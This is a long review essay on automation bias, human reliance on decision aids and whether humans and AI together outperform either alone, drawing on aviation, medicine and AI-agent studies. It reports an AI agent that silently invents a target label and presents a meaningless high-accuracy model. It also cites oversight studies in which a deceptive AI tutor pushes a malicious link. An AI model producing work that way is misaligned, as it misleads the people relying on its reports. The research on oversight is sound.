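# How experts and novices rely on automated decision support in multi-step work, and how agency passes to the machine

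## From cockpit automation to AI agents: the background

Automated decision support gives a person information, a recommendation or a draft while the person keeps the final decision. Examples include cockpit warning lights and chatbots that draft reports. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have examined such aids since the years after the Second World War, and they noticed early that an aid also changes the work of the person it helps. AI agents extend the subject to systems that carry out tasks of many steps, taking actions themselves between one human instruction and the next. A person may therefore receive finished work without having seen how it was produced.

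Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a company could predict which of its employees will leave. The analyst gives an AI agent a task description and a dataset on how people in the company work. The agent returns a notebook, a document that combines program code, its output and commentary. The notebook contains a trained model that looks right and has an accuracy of about 90 percent or more, but is useless for predicting who will leave.

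Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, built a study of 20 professionals around this task, which a large US software company had used in hiring data scientists. The dataset has no column that records who left, and the task description warns of this. When the researchers tried the task with a single prompt, the agent built a stand-in for the missing column from other columns, then trained a model to predict the stand-in from those same columns. If *x* is the data on an employee and *y* is the label, the outcome that the model should learn to predict, then the agent sets *y* = *g*(*x*), where *g* is a rule it made up, and trains a model *f* on *x* to reproduce *y*. High accuracy then shows only that *f* resembles *g*, because neither has been compared with actual resignations. Data scientists call this error label leakage.

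An experienced data scientist would probably ask where the label came from. Such a person is a domain expert, someone with knowledge and practice in the task at hand. Domain expertise is separate from experience with AI tools, so a designer who works with agents every day may still be a novice at predictive modelling. Trust is the analyst's expectation that the agent will perform well. Reliance is what the analyst does with the output, whether following, changing or rejecting it. Ma and colleagues treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour because the two don't always match. A worker may think an agent is highly accurate and still keep a task that matters to them personally, and an analyst with a deadline may hand in a notebook they half doubt.

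The analyst still makes the final decision, since nobody forces the company to use the notebook. But the agent has already decided what counts as leaving, and the result depends on that choice.

### Flight decks and undersea vehicles

In the years after 1945, engineers divided work between people and machines at the design stage, using lists of what each does better. The best known is the Fitts list of 1951. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), who took part in this history, recount in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* that automation then mainly took over physical functions. Computers made it possible to automate decisions as well, and a fixed list was a poor guide to doing so.

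The first model of the new arrangement came from remote control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In what Sheridan called supervisory control, the operator instructs a computer instead of steering the machine directly. The computer runs the physical process, and the operator watches and steps in when necessary. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, suggest that one of Sheridan's diagrams may be among the earliest pictures of a "human in the loop". In it, sensors feed a controller, the controller drives a motor or an arm, and a longer path runs through the person. They object to how the phrase is now used for AI, because a system that scores loan applications has no such return path, and the phrase doesn't specify what the human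 does.

In *Flight-Deck Automation*, written for NASA, Wiener and Curry (1980) said the question had become whether engineers should automate a cockpit function, rather than whether they could. They saw benefits in automation. The ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew that the aircraft is too close to the terrain, had been compulsory in the United States since 1974, and collisions with terrain had dropped dramatically, although pilots complained about false alarms. But they also described accidents, such as that of a twin-engined Nord 262 that took off from Los Angeles. It had a device that sensed a loss of engine power and automatically turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind, so that the crew would not shut down the wrong engine. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device acted on the right engine, which had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left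 engine, which was running, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

In another of their cases, from December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. The autopilot was flying the aircraft, and it disengaged without the crew noticing. The aircraft went into a slow descending spiral and hit the ground, even though an altitude chime had sounded and the cockpit equipment showed everything the crew needed to know.

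### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned such observations into an argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper mostly about industrial process plants, with examples from aviation. She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) borrow the word from her in *The ironies of 'human factors'* to describe a solution that makes a problem bigger.

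The argument begins with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection and include dealing with abnormal conditions. The operator must now monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also lack knowledge of the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come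 into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but someone must then notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring a written log does not ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Asking the operator to check the computer's decisions is also a problem in principle, because the company installed the computer to make those decisions better or faster than the operator. The operator cannot check each step in real time, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgment was too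 weak to make the decision in the first place, it is unclear why it should overrule the machine.

Bainbridge suspected that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

The paper rests on reasoning and on scattered studies, some of which point the other way. In one that Bainbridge cites, pilots reported planning more deeply under autopilot when the aircraft itself had a fault, presumably because they were free to think. Bainbridge also ties much of the difficulty to time pressure, and describes people who work without it as impressive problem solvers. The argument therefore applies less fully to office work, where the analyst with the notebook has no process running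 out of control and could in principle take the time to read the code. It is still difficult to check work one did not do, and this may be worse for a novice who delegates predictive modelling to an agent, because the novice, unlike Bainbridge's operator, never had the skill.

### Out of the loop, and the naming of automation bias

In the 1990s researchers named one part of this the out-of-the-loop problem. People perform worse when they must step back into a task after automation has removed them from active control. They are slower to notice a failure and to work out what to do. Wilson and colleagues point out that Endsley and Kiris, who wrote about the problem in 1995, mainly meant a loop of information. A person may still hold the controls but have lost track of the situation.

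Wickens, a contributor to the history by Hancock and colleagues, traces the loss to two mechanisms. Operators become complacent, relying on the aid and looking less. They also no longer benefit from what psychologists call the generation effect, people's tendency to remember actions better when they came up with them themselves. Together these mechanisms suggest that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload but worsens the response to failure. Wickens warns against treating this trade-off as a law. In a 2010 analysis, he and co-workers found that more automation did not necessarily worsen the response to failures, and he sees hints that clear displays and training for the unexpected can protect it.

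Automation bias is the tendency to use an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. Unlike the out-of-the-loop problem, which concerns what happens after a failure, it concerns how people use an aid's output while everything seems to be in order. The term had appeared in the title of a NASA paper by 1996, in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). In a later study of pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied it to errors that arise when a pilot treats the aid's cues as a mental shortcut and stops looking closely at the other instruments.

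In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that people make with automated aids. A commission error is doing something wrong because the aid advised it. Aviation Today (2000) reported on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alerting display announced an engine fire that did not exist. The pilots had been reminded during their preparation that five other indicators of fire were available, but nearly all of them shut down an engine. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it. In one of Skitka's experiments, some students flew a simulated aircraft with a monitoring aid that announced when a gauge moved into its red zone, and others flew without one. The aid failed to announce a few of these events, and the students who had it missed more of those events than the students who did not.

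Following a false alarm is not always proof of bias. Wiener and Curry describe a DC-9 at Denver whose stall warning went off as it was about to leave the ground, although airspeed and attitude were normal. The crew braked, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. The crew had a split second to decide, and Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had little choice but to believe the warning. The analyst with the notebook has more time and can make both errors at once, by recommending the model because the agent reported high accuracy and overlooking the invented label because the agent did not flag it.

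### From the cockpit to the ward and the office

Medical researchers took up the same questions with their own systems. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how research on decision support changed with the technology. Early systems followed rules written by experts, and researchers asked how much of a task to automate. With machine learning, they began to ask when a person should rely on a prediction that is good but imperfect. An aid can also fail because trained people ignore it. The paper's subject, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction of the body to infection), is an example. Developers have built several systems that recommend a treatment from a patient's vital signs and laboratory values, but according to Sivaraman and colleagues, hospitals have adopted none of them, partly because the advice does not fit the way experts decide.

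Policy researchers have extended the older worry about automation to AI in general. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists false legal accusations and deaths among the harms automation bias has already caused. In office work, the users have changed as much as the systems. Pilots and plant operators had trained for the tasks that machines took over, but Ma and colleagues cite an analysis in which 16.8 percent of workplace ChatGPT use involved work outside the user's own occupation. In those cases, the person checking the output is likely to be a novice.

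### Two ways of dividing the work

A level of automation is how much of a task the machine does without the person. The ten-step scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank runs from a computer that gives no help to one that decides and acts without regard to the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that a system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For example, a machine may gather all the information but leave every decision to the person.

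The step from level 5 to level 6 on the scale matters more than the steps on either side of it. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead, so it acts even if a distracted supervisor does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the person's role changes in kind between the two levels.

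These levels start from the machine. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, proposed a Human Agency Scale that starts from how much human involvement a task requires:

- **H1:** the agent does the whole task alone.
- **H2:** the agent needs a little human input to do its best.
- **H3:** agent and person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
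- **H4:** the agent cannot complete the task successfully without human input.
- **H5:** the agent cannot function unless a person stays involved throughout.

Some tasks suit an agent working alone, so a higher number on the scale is not better in itself. The researchers collected ratings from 1,500 US workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and H3 was the most common preference in 45.2 percent of the occupations. These ratings may not exactly measure preference, because the survey asked how much collaboration a task would need rather than how much the worker would like. Placement on the scale is also rough, as the 52 AI experts who rated the same tasks reached an agreement of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

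The two schemes can be compared on three of the systems above. The placements are interpretations of the definitions, since none of these researchers rated these systems.

| System | Gathering and analysis | Decision | Action | Human Agency Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground proximity warning | Machine | Pilot, after a warning | Pilot | H5 |
| Sepsis treatment recommender | Machine, from the patient's data | Physician, after a recommendation | Physician and staff | H4 |
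| AI agent given the notebook task in one prompt | Machine | Machine, for nearly every choice along the way | Machine; the analyst accepts or rejects the result | Used as H1 or H2 |

The last row shows why both schemes are useful. Ma and colleagues chose a task that neither a person nor a model could complete adequately alone in the 30 minutes allowed. The scale's wording puts the task at H3 or above, but a user who delegates it in a single prompt treats it as H1 or H2. The level of automation can also change during a task. An agent that waits for approval before each action works at level 5, but users can now easily waive those approvals, which moves the agent to a higher level.

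### Hybrid intelligence

H3 is close to hybrid intelligence, which has its own literature and means combining human and machine abilities to achieve what neither can alone. The term in this sense dates to papers by Dellermann and colleagues in 2019 and Akata and colleagues in 2020. Its promise was that AI would augment people rather than replace them. Bainbridge had already complained that the Fitts list divided tasks between people and machines without addressing how the two would work together.

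Baum and Laux use the term "hybrid intelligence" more narrowly, only for cases where a person's judgment depends on how the machine presents the situation, as when a surgeon sees structures beneath the tissue through a digital overlay. The person could not have reached the same judgment without the system. They describe breast cancer screening as complementary instead. Software flags likely abnormalities, and a radiologist examines the image, considers the patient's history and decides, so each forms a separate judgment before the two are combined. An analyst who knows the dataset only from the agent's notebook is in the same position as the surgeon. The analyst's approval is a weak check on the agent, because the evidence behind it also comes from the agent.

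## Whether people and AI together do better than either alone

An AI aid can improve a person's work and still leave the pair worse than the AI would have been by itself. Complementarity is the stricter result, in which human and AI together outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by comparing errors on a set of cases with known answers. If *L* is the error each party makes on that set, the team achieves complementarity when

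*L*(team) < min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)}.

Mere improvement on the unaided person, often called augmentation, requires only that *L*(team) < *L*(human).

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with an AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. The same experimenters used the same interface to test people on classifying pictures of birds, with an AI that was again 73 percent accurate. People were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with advice. Advice improved people's accuracy in both tasks, which is augmentation, but only in the bird task did people with advice also outperform the AI alone, which is complementarity.

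The right comparison depends on whether the work could be left to the AI. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation, meaning that people with AI do better than people alone, as a useful measure. The stricter definition, that the two together do better than either alone, applies only to tasks that each can do alone, which excludes work like the notebook task of Ma and colleagues.

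### How much there is to gain

A team can beat both its members only if they make different mistakes and something in the arrangement picks out who is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured these two requirements separately. They gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and to paid online raters who were not domain experts. Some questions tested graduate-level science or the reading of long stories. Others showed a transcript and asked whether an AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. The human answer was the majority view of about three raters, and the AI answer was the most common of 20 attempts. The 952 test questions divided as follows:

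| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans right** | 390 | 85 |
| **Humans wrong** | 266 | 211 |

The humans and the AI were both right on 390 questions. The humans were also right on 85 that the AI missed, for a total of 475 (49.9 percent), and the AI was right on 266 that the humans missed, for a total of 656 (68.9 percent). A referee who always picked the right answer when either had it would score 741 (77.8 percent), since both were wrong on the remaining 211. Choosing between the two answers could therefore add at most 8.9 percentage points to the AI's score, from the 85 questions that only the humans got right.

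Xu and colleagues used confidence to choose between human and AI answers. The raters and the model both stated how sure they were, and the researchers used separate questions to rescale these ratings to match actual accuracy. Their hybrid took the human answer when the AI's confidence was low enough and the humans' was high enough. It reached 69.3 percent accuracy, answering four more questions correctly than the AI alone. The hybrid took the human answer on only 9 of the 85 questions that the humans got right and the AI got wrong, so it must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

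It captured so little because the model was often confidently wrong. On the 76 valuable questions that stayed with the AI, its average confidence was 0.70, not far below its 0.77 on questions it got right and the humans got wrong. Its confidence was lowest, at 0.52, on questions that neither the AI nor the humans could answer, so handing those over gains nothing. Even a threshold chosen with hindsight would have reached only 69.5 percent.

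The transcripts of possible deception supplied 28 of the 85 valuable questions, although they made up less than a fifth of the test. On these transcripts, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. But the errors had a pattern. In one set, raters noticed when a supposed tutor steered a conversation towards obtaining a researcher's email address, while the model detected suspicious links. A referee that used this pattern could send each kind of case to the raters or the model, whichever handles it better.

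The gain of 0.4 points is too small to count as evidence of complementarity, since the study had only about a 5 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The 85 questions are also specific to these raters and this model. Domain experts would probably have known more about the science questions, where the lay raters' majority answer was right 44 percent of the time.

### When people see the AI's answer first

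A designer can also help people before they answer. Xu and colleagues tested this on 122 questions the model was unsure about. Individual raters scored 28.4 percent unaided and 38.3 percent when they saw the model's two likeliest answers with short explanations, just above the model's own 37.7 percent. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had right, where raters agreed with it more often and their scores rose from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. On questions it had wrong, their scores rose from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

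In another condition, the model split each question into subtasks, and people helped with those where its confidence was low. This worked for factual questions that need several lookups in a row but failed on every deception transcript. In one of them, a tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about topics such as weeds and groundcover, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The raters could not use their strengths because the model's subtasks had already defined the work.

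*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 3,957 questions and two stronger models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The human majority scored 62.5 percent and Sonnet 65.3 percent, a smaller gap than before, and a perfect referee would have scored 78.0 percent. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, the best referee tested for each averaged 0.3 points below the better single party. Choosing by the content of the question corrected more of the AI's errors than one confidence-based method did, but it also overruled more correct AI answers.

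Their results on assistance are more worrying:

| | All questions | Questions that model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided humans | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Humans shown up to three candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Humans working through subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, the raters were slightly more accurate overall but much less likely to be right where Gemini was wrong. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would miss that they had become less useful as a check. Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between conditions and do not identify a causal effect. They also found that human errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60), so an unaided person was a more independent second opinion than another model.

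### What 106 experiments found

These two studies are consistent with the wider evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. They found 106 experiments, with 370 effect sizes. To compare results across experiments, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

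On average, people and AI together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but the combination was a fairly large gain over people alone (+0.64). The typical experiment was thus more like the one with hotel reviews than the one with birds. The average is a poor guide to any particular system, however, because nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments.

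Part of that variation depends on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to follow advice about it.

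That explanation seems to imply that domain experts should benefit more, yet the type of participant made no significant difference in the analysis. Both can be true if the benefit depends on being better than the particular AI at the particular task. A specialist working with a still stronger AI is then in the same position as the amateur reading hotel reviews. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence did not help significantly either, although researchers had put much effort into both features.

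Results also varied by task, with an average loss of 0.27 when people chose among fixed options and an average gain of 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes concerned creation, and their average could be zero, so the evidence shows that creation tasks went better than decision tasks but does not establish complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI doing the routine parts. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked one of the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is also uncertain.

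The newest of these experiments appeared seven months after the release of ChatGPT. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and where AI was already better, combinations did worse than AI alone. Xu, Shi and their co-workers study recent language models and show where the possible gain from combining people and AI is lost. But they used questions with right answers, so they don't test the more hopeful result about tasks that involve creating something.

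### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a mathematical account of why assistance might help at one level of AI capability and harm at another. In their model, a person must estimate an unknown quantity, and there are many small, independent clues to it. The person has some of the clues and the AI has some. The overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

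A person who knew exactly which clues they shared with the AI could discount them, and would then never do worse by hearing its advice. Amin and colleagues assume instead that people treat the advice as independent evidence, an error economists call correlation neglect. For example, a physician reads an X-ray, sees that the AI agrees, and becomes more certain, even though the AI read the same X-ray.

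Physicians can greatly overestimate the chance of disease if they treat an AI's finding as independent of their own when both rest on the same evidence. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and that the physician and the AI each detect 70 percent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy patients. The chance of disease is 6.5 percent after one positive finding and 83.1 percent after two independent ones. If both findings come from the same shadow on the same image, the chance stays close to 6.5 percent, but a physician who neglects the overlap believes it is about 83 percent.

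In the general model, let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* the precision of the person's own information and *a* that of the AI's, where higher precision means less error. With *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*, the expected squared errors are:

- **human alone:** 1/(*p* + *h*)
- **AI alone:** 1/(*p* + *a*)
- **human with AI:** 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*²

The last term is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when *λ* is zero. Setting *p* and *h* to 1, so that an AI with *a* = 1 is exactly as good as the person, gives these ranges:

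| Overlap *λ* | AI capability *a* at which the assisted person beats both |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | anything up to 3.11 |
| 0.45 | anything up to 1.55 |
| 0.67 | between 0.68 and 1.10 |
| 0.75 or more | none |

When the overlap is 0.67, an AI weaker than 0.68 makes the person do worse, because it mostly repeats what the person already knows. An AI stronger than 1.10 does better alone. The person and the AI do better together than either alone only when the AI's strength is between these limits, and at an overlap of 0.75 this range disappears.

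Under the model, domain experts might gain less from an aid than novices do because they already have more of the clues it uses. Its advice therefore contains less that is new to them and more that they may count twice. The model also implies that AI alone will eventually do better than people and AI together in every field, but only if people never learn to allow for the overlap between their clues and the AI's. A person who used the advice perfectly would always add something.

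Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real work to future research, so the numbers in the table illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions for any particular hospital or office. The person in the model also always forms their own view and weighs the AI by its true precision. The model therefore doesn't cover the error of skipping one's own analysis because an answer is already on the screen.

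### Gains and disappointments in medicine

Medicine has produced some of the best evidence that AI assistance improves results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, nearly 106,000 women had a mammogram read either by two radiologists, the usual practice, or with AI support. The AI scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. Low-risk images then went to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings in the AI-supported group, and false alarms hardly increased.

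In colonoscopy, software watches the live video and draws a box around possible polyps. In a 2023 meta-analysis in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 randomised trials with more than 18,000 patients. Endoscopists using the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 44.0 percent of patients, compared with 35.9 percent without it. The trials did not measure how well endoscopists find adenomas after the software they have been using is turned off.

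Both results are gains over existing practice, which is what patients care about. Neither establishes complementarity, because no trial tested the AI alone. Such a test would make no sense for colonoscopy, since the software cannot steer the instrument.

Pooled diagnoses come closer to showing that people and AI do better together than alone. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller and colleagues combined physicians' lists of possible diagnoses for 2,133 written cases with lists from five language models. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. A fixed rule combined the lists, and no physician saw a model's answer before giving their own, so the models could not influence the physicians' judgments.

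Physicians have not always diagnosed better when they could consult a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference tools, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Neither fully trained physicians nor those still in training clearly benefited from access to GPT-4.

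The 92 percent comes from only three runs. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave the model, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and Goh and colleagues suggest this difference as one explanation for the gap. Another possible explanation is that the physicians saw good advice and did not take it, but the trial did not record what they thought before consulting the model.

Seven other clinical studies did record this. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected experiments in which clinicians gave a judgment, saw the AI's and then decided. They prove that, if the final decision never departs from an answer on which both parties agree, the combination beats both exactly when two conditions hold. Decisions that side with the human against the AI must be right more often than wrong, and so must decisions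 that side with the AI against the human. In all seven studies, clinicians who switched to the AI's answer were right more often than not. The studies differed in what happened when clinicians kept their own:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own answer against the AI: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
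| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Inflamed lesions, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Colorectal lesions, video clips | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |

Complementarity appeared in the last three, where the clinicians were at least as good as the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same division. The colorectal study also tested the AI alone, which the colonoscopy trials did not, though on a different task, since the endoscopists diagnosed lesions already in view. The spinal study was small, with seven orthopaedists and 12 images. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI.

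Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the clinicians in the first four studies lost accuracy mainly by under-reliance, rejecting AI advice that was right. The radiologists reading knee scans held on to a wrong answer against the AI's right one 238 times, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times. The first error was also more common in the other three studies. Campagner and colleagues instead call the pattern a "dominance trap", and warn that a strong AI can lead people to stop correcting it. Many of the lay raters in Xu's and Shi's studies did follow advice that was wrong. One difference is that the clinicians had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

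### Does advice help where it is cheap to check?

Xu and colleagues propose an explanation that could cover both kinds of failure. After reading individual questions and answers, they concluded that a suggestion helps when checking it takes less effort than working without it. A reader who has missed a detail in a long story can find it quickly once a suggested answer shows them what to look for. But few people will work through a deeply nested logical expression to check an answer they have been given.

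Much of the other evidence also fits the idea that ease of checking matters. Someone who knows birds can compare a suggested species with the picture, and an endoscopist can inspect a boxed polyp at a glance. Checking is harder for a reader with little to compare a suspicious hotel review to, or for a physician who doubts a list of diagnoses and must redo much of the reasoning. This explanation would also give domain experts an advantage, because knowledge makes checking easier. An experienced data scientist can find out in a minute where the labels in an agent's notebook came from, while a novice may not know to check.

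Being able to check answers did not reliably protect raters from wrong suggestions in Xu's study. Raters were allowed to use a search engine, which was enough to check many of the factual questions. Unaided raters did well on the simple ones. All 12 factual questions that humans got right and the AI got wrong needed only a single lookup. Yet such factual questions made up 8 of the 15 cases in which wrong suggestions led raters away from an answer that unaided raters had found, and only 1 of the 24 in which raters benefited from a right suggestion. In Shi's study, candidate answers lowered accuracy on factual questions from the same source by 26 points. This may be because accepting a suggested answer takes even less effort than a search.

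Long stories are the best example in favour of the idea, but they also supplied 7 of the 20 cases in which raters failed to take up a correct suggestion, apparently because they had formed a firm opinion on first reading. Easy checking therefore seems to help but not to be enough, since a person must also have some reason to check. The idea remains a hypothesis, because Xu and colleagues sorted the cases after seeing the results and did not measure how much effort checking took. The bird and hotel tasks also differ in people's skill as well as in how easily they could verify advice. A proper test would vary the effort of checking while keeping the people and the AI's accuracy the same.

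### Is complementarity the right goal?

Given how rarely experiments achieve it, some researchers doubt that complementarity should be the standard for human-AI work. Ferrario and colleagues set out four objections:

- The concept has little theory behind it. It records that a team did better, without explaining how.
- It is available only afterwards. Calculating it requires the right answers, so it cannot tell a physician whom to believe about today's patient.
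- It concerns relative accuracy alone. Two poor performers achieve it by being slightly less poor together, and a good average can hide more errors for one group of patients.
- It ignores size and cost. A tiny gain that takes hours of extra attention counts the same as a large one that takes none.

Ferrario and colleagues defend the concept of complementarity but give it a more limited role. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A patient usually cannot check a diagnosis, but can reasonably ask whether the process behind it is reliable. On this view, a history of complementarity is one piece of evidence that a certain way of combining physician and AI is reliable for a certain task. Other evidence includes the user's competence and whether performance holds up when the AI changes. They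 also want researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity" and report how much time and effort a gain requires.

This answers the complaint about timing, since a track record can guide a decision before anyone knows the outcome. The complaints about relative accuracy and cost largely stand, so the defence depends on the other evidence. It is less clear what a patient gains from comparing the team with each member alone. A patient deciding how far to believe a result needs the team's own error rate, and the hybrid in Xu's study was still wrong on three questions in ten, even though it scored higher than both its members. The comparison matters more to the hospital, which must decide whether to pay for both physician and AI.

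For that decision, average accuracy may be the wrong measure of error. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few rare but disastrous mistakes can be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average. The formal definition allows for this because *L* can weight some errors more heavily than others. If a missed cancer counts more than a false alarm, a team can have a lower *L* than either the person or the AI alone, even if one of them is right more often.

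## How saved effort turns into missed errors

Some raters in the study by Xu and colleagues accepted wrong answers when they could have looked up the correct ones. This can happen when an aid offers an answer, or gives no warning, which suggests that nothing is wrong, and the person then checks less of the other evidence. Checking less saves effort and usually does no harm, because the aid is usually right. When the aid is wrong, though, the person may have skipped the evidence that would have revealed the error.

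Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured this in students who flew a simulated aircraft with or without a monitoring aid. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time. Students without it responded to the same events 97 percent of the time, so the gauges were not hard to read. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

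Researchers cannot tell from these error rates whether the students had stopped looking at the gauges or had looked and believed the aid anyway. To find out, they have to measure effort and checking as well as errors.

### Measuring load and checking together

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands of a person at a given time. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* describes the traditional scoring, in which people rate each of the six from 0 to 100 and then compare them in pairs to decide how much each should count. Because the comparisons take time, many researchers now skip them and average the six ratings.

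Another method is to give people a simple secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. If they respond more slowly, the main task is probably taking up more of their capacity. Unlike a questionnaire, which relies on memory, this method measures load during the work. However, the extra task can disturb that work.

In *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, 40 clinicians rated their effort, mental demand and time pressure after one session writing notes their usual way and another using an AI that drafts them. These ratings can show that a session felt easier, but not whether the clinician was only spared the typing or also stopped reading the note.

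In a Sydney experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured errors, checking and load in the same people. They had 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one medicine that was unsafe for that patient. In three scenarios the system warned about the unsafe medicine. In another three it missed the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one instead. In the remaining three it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. The students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen at any time, and the researchers told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them.

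| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

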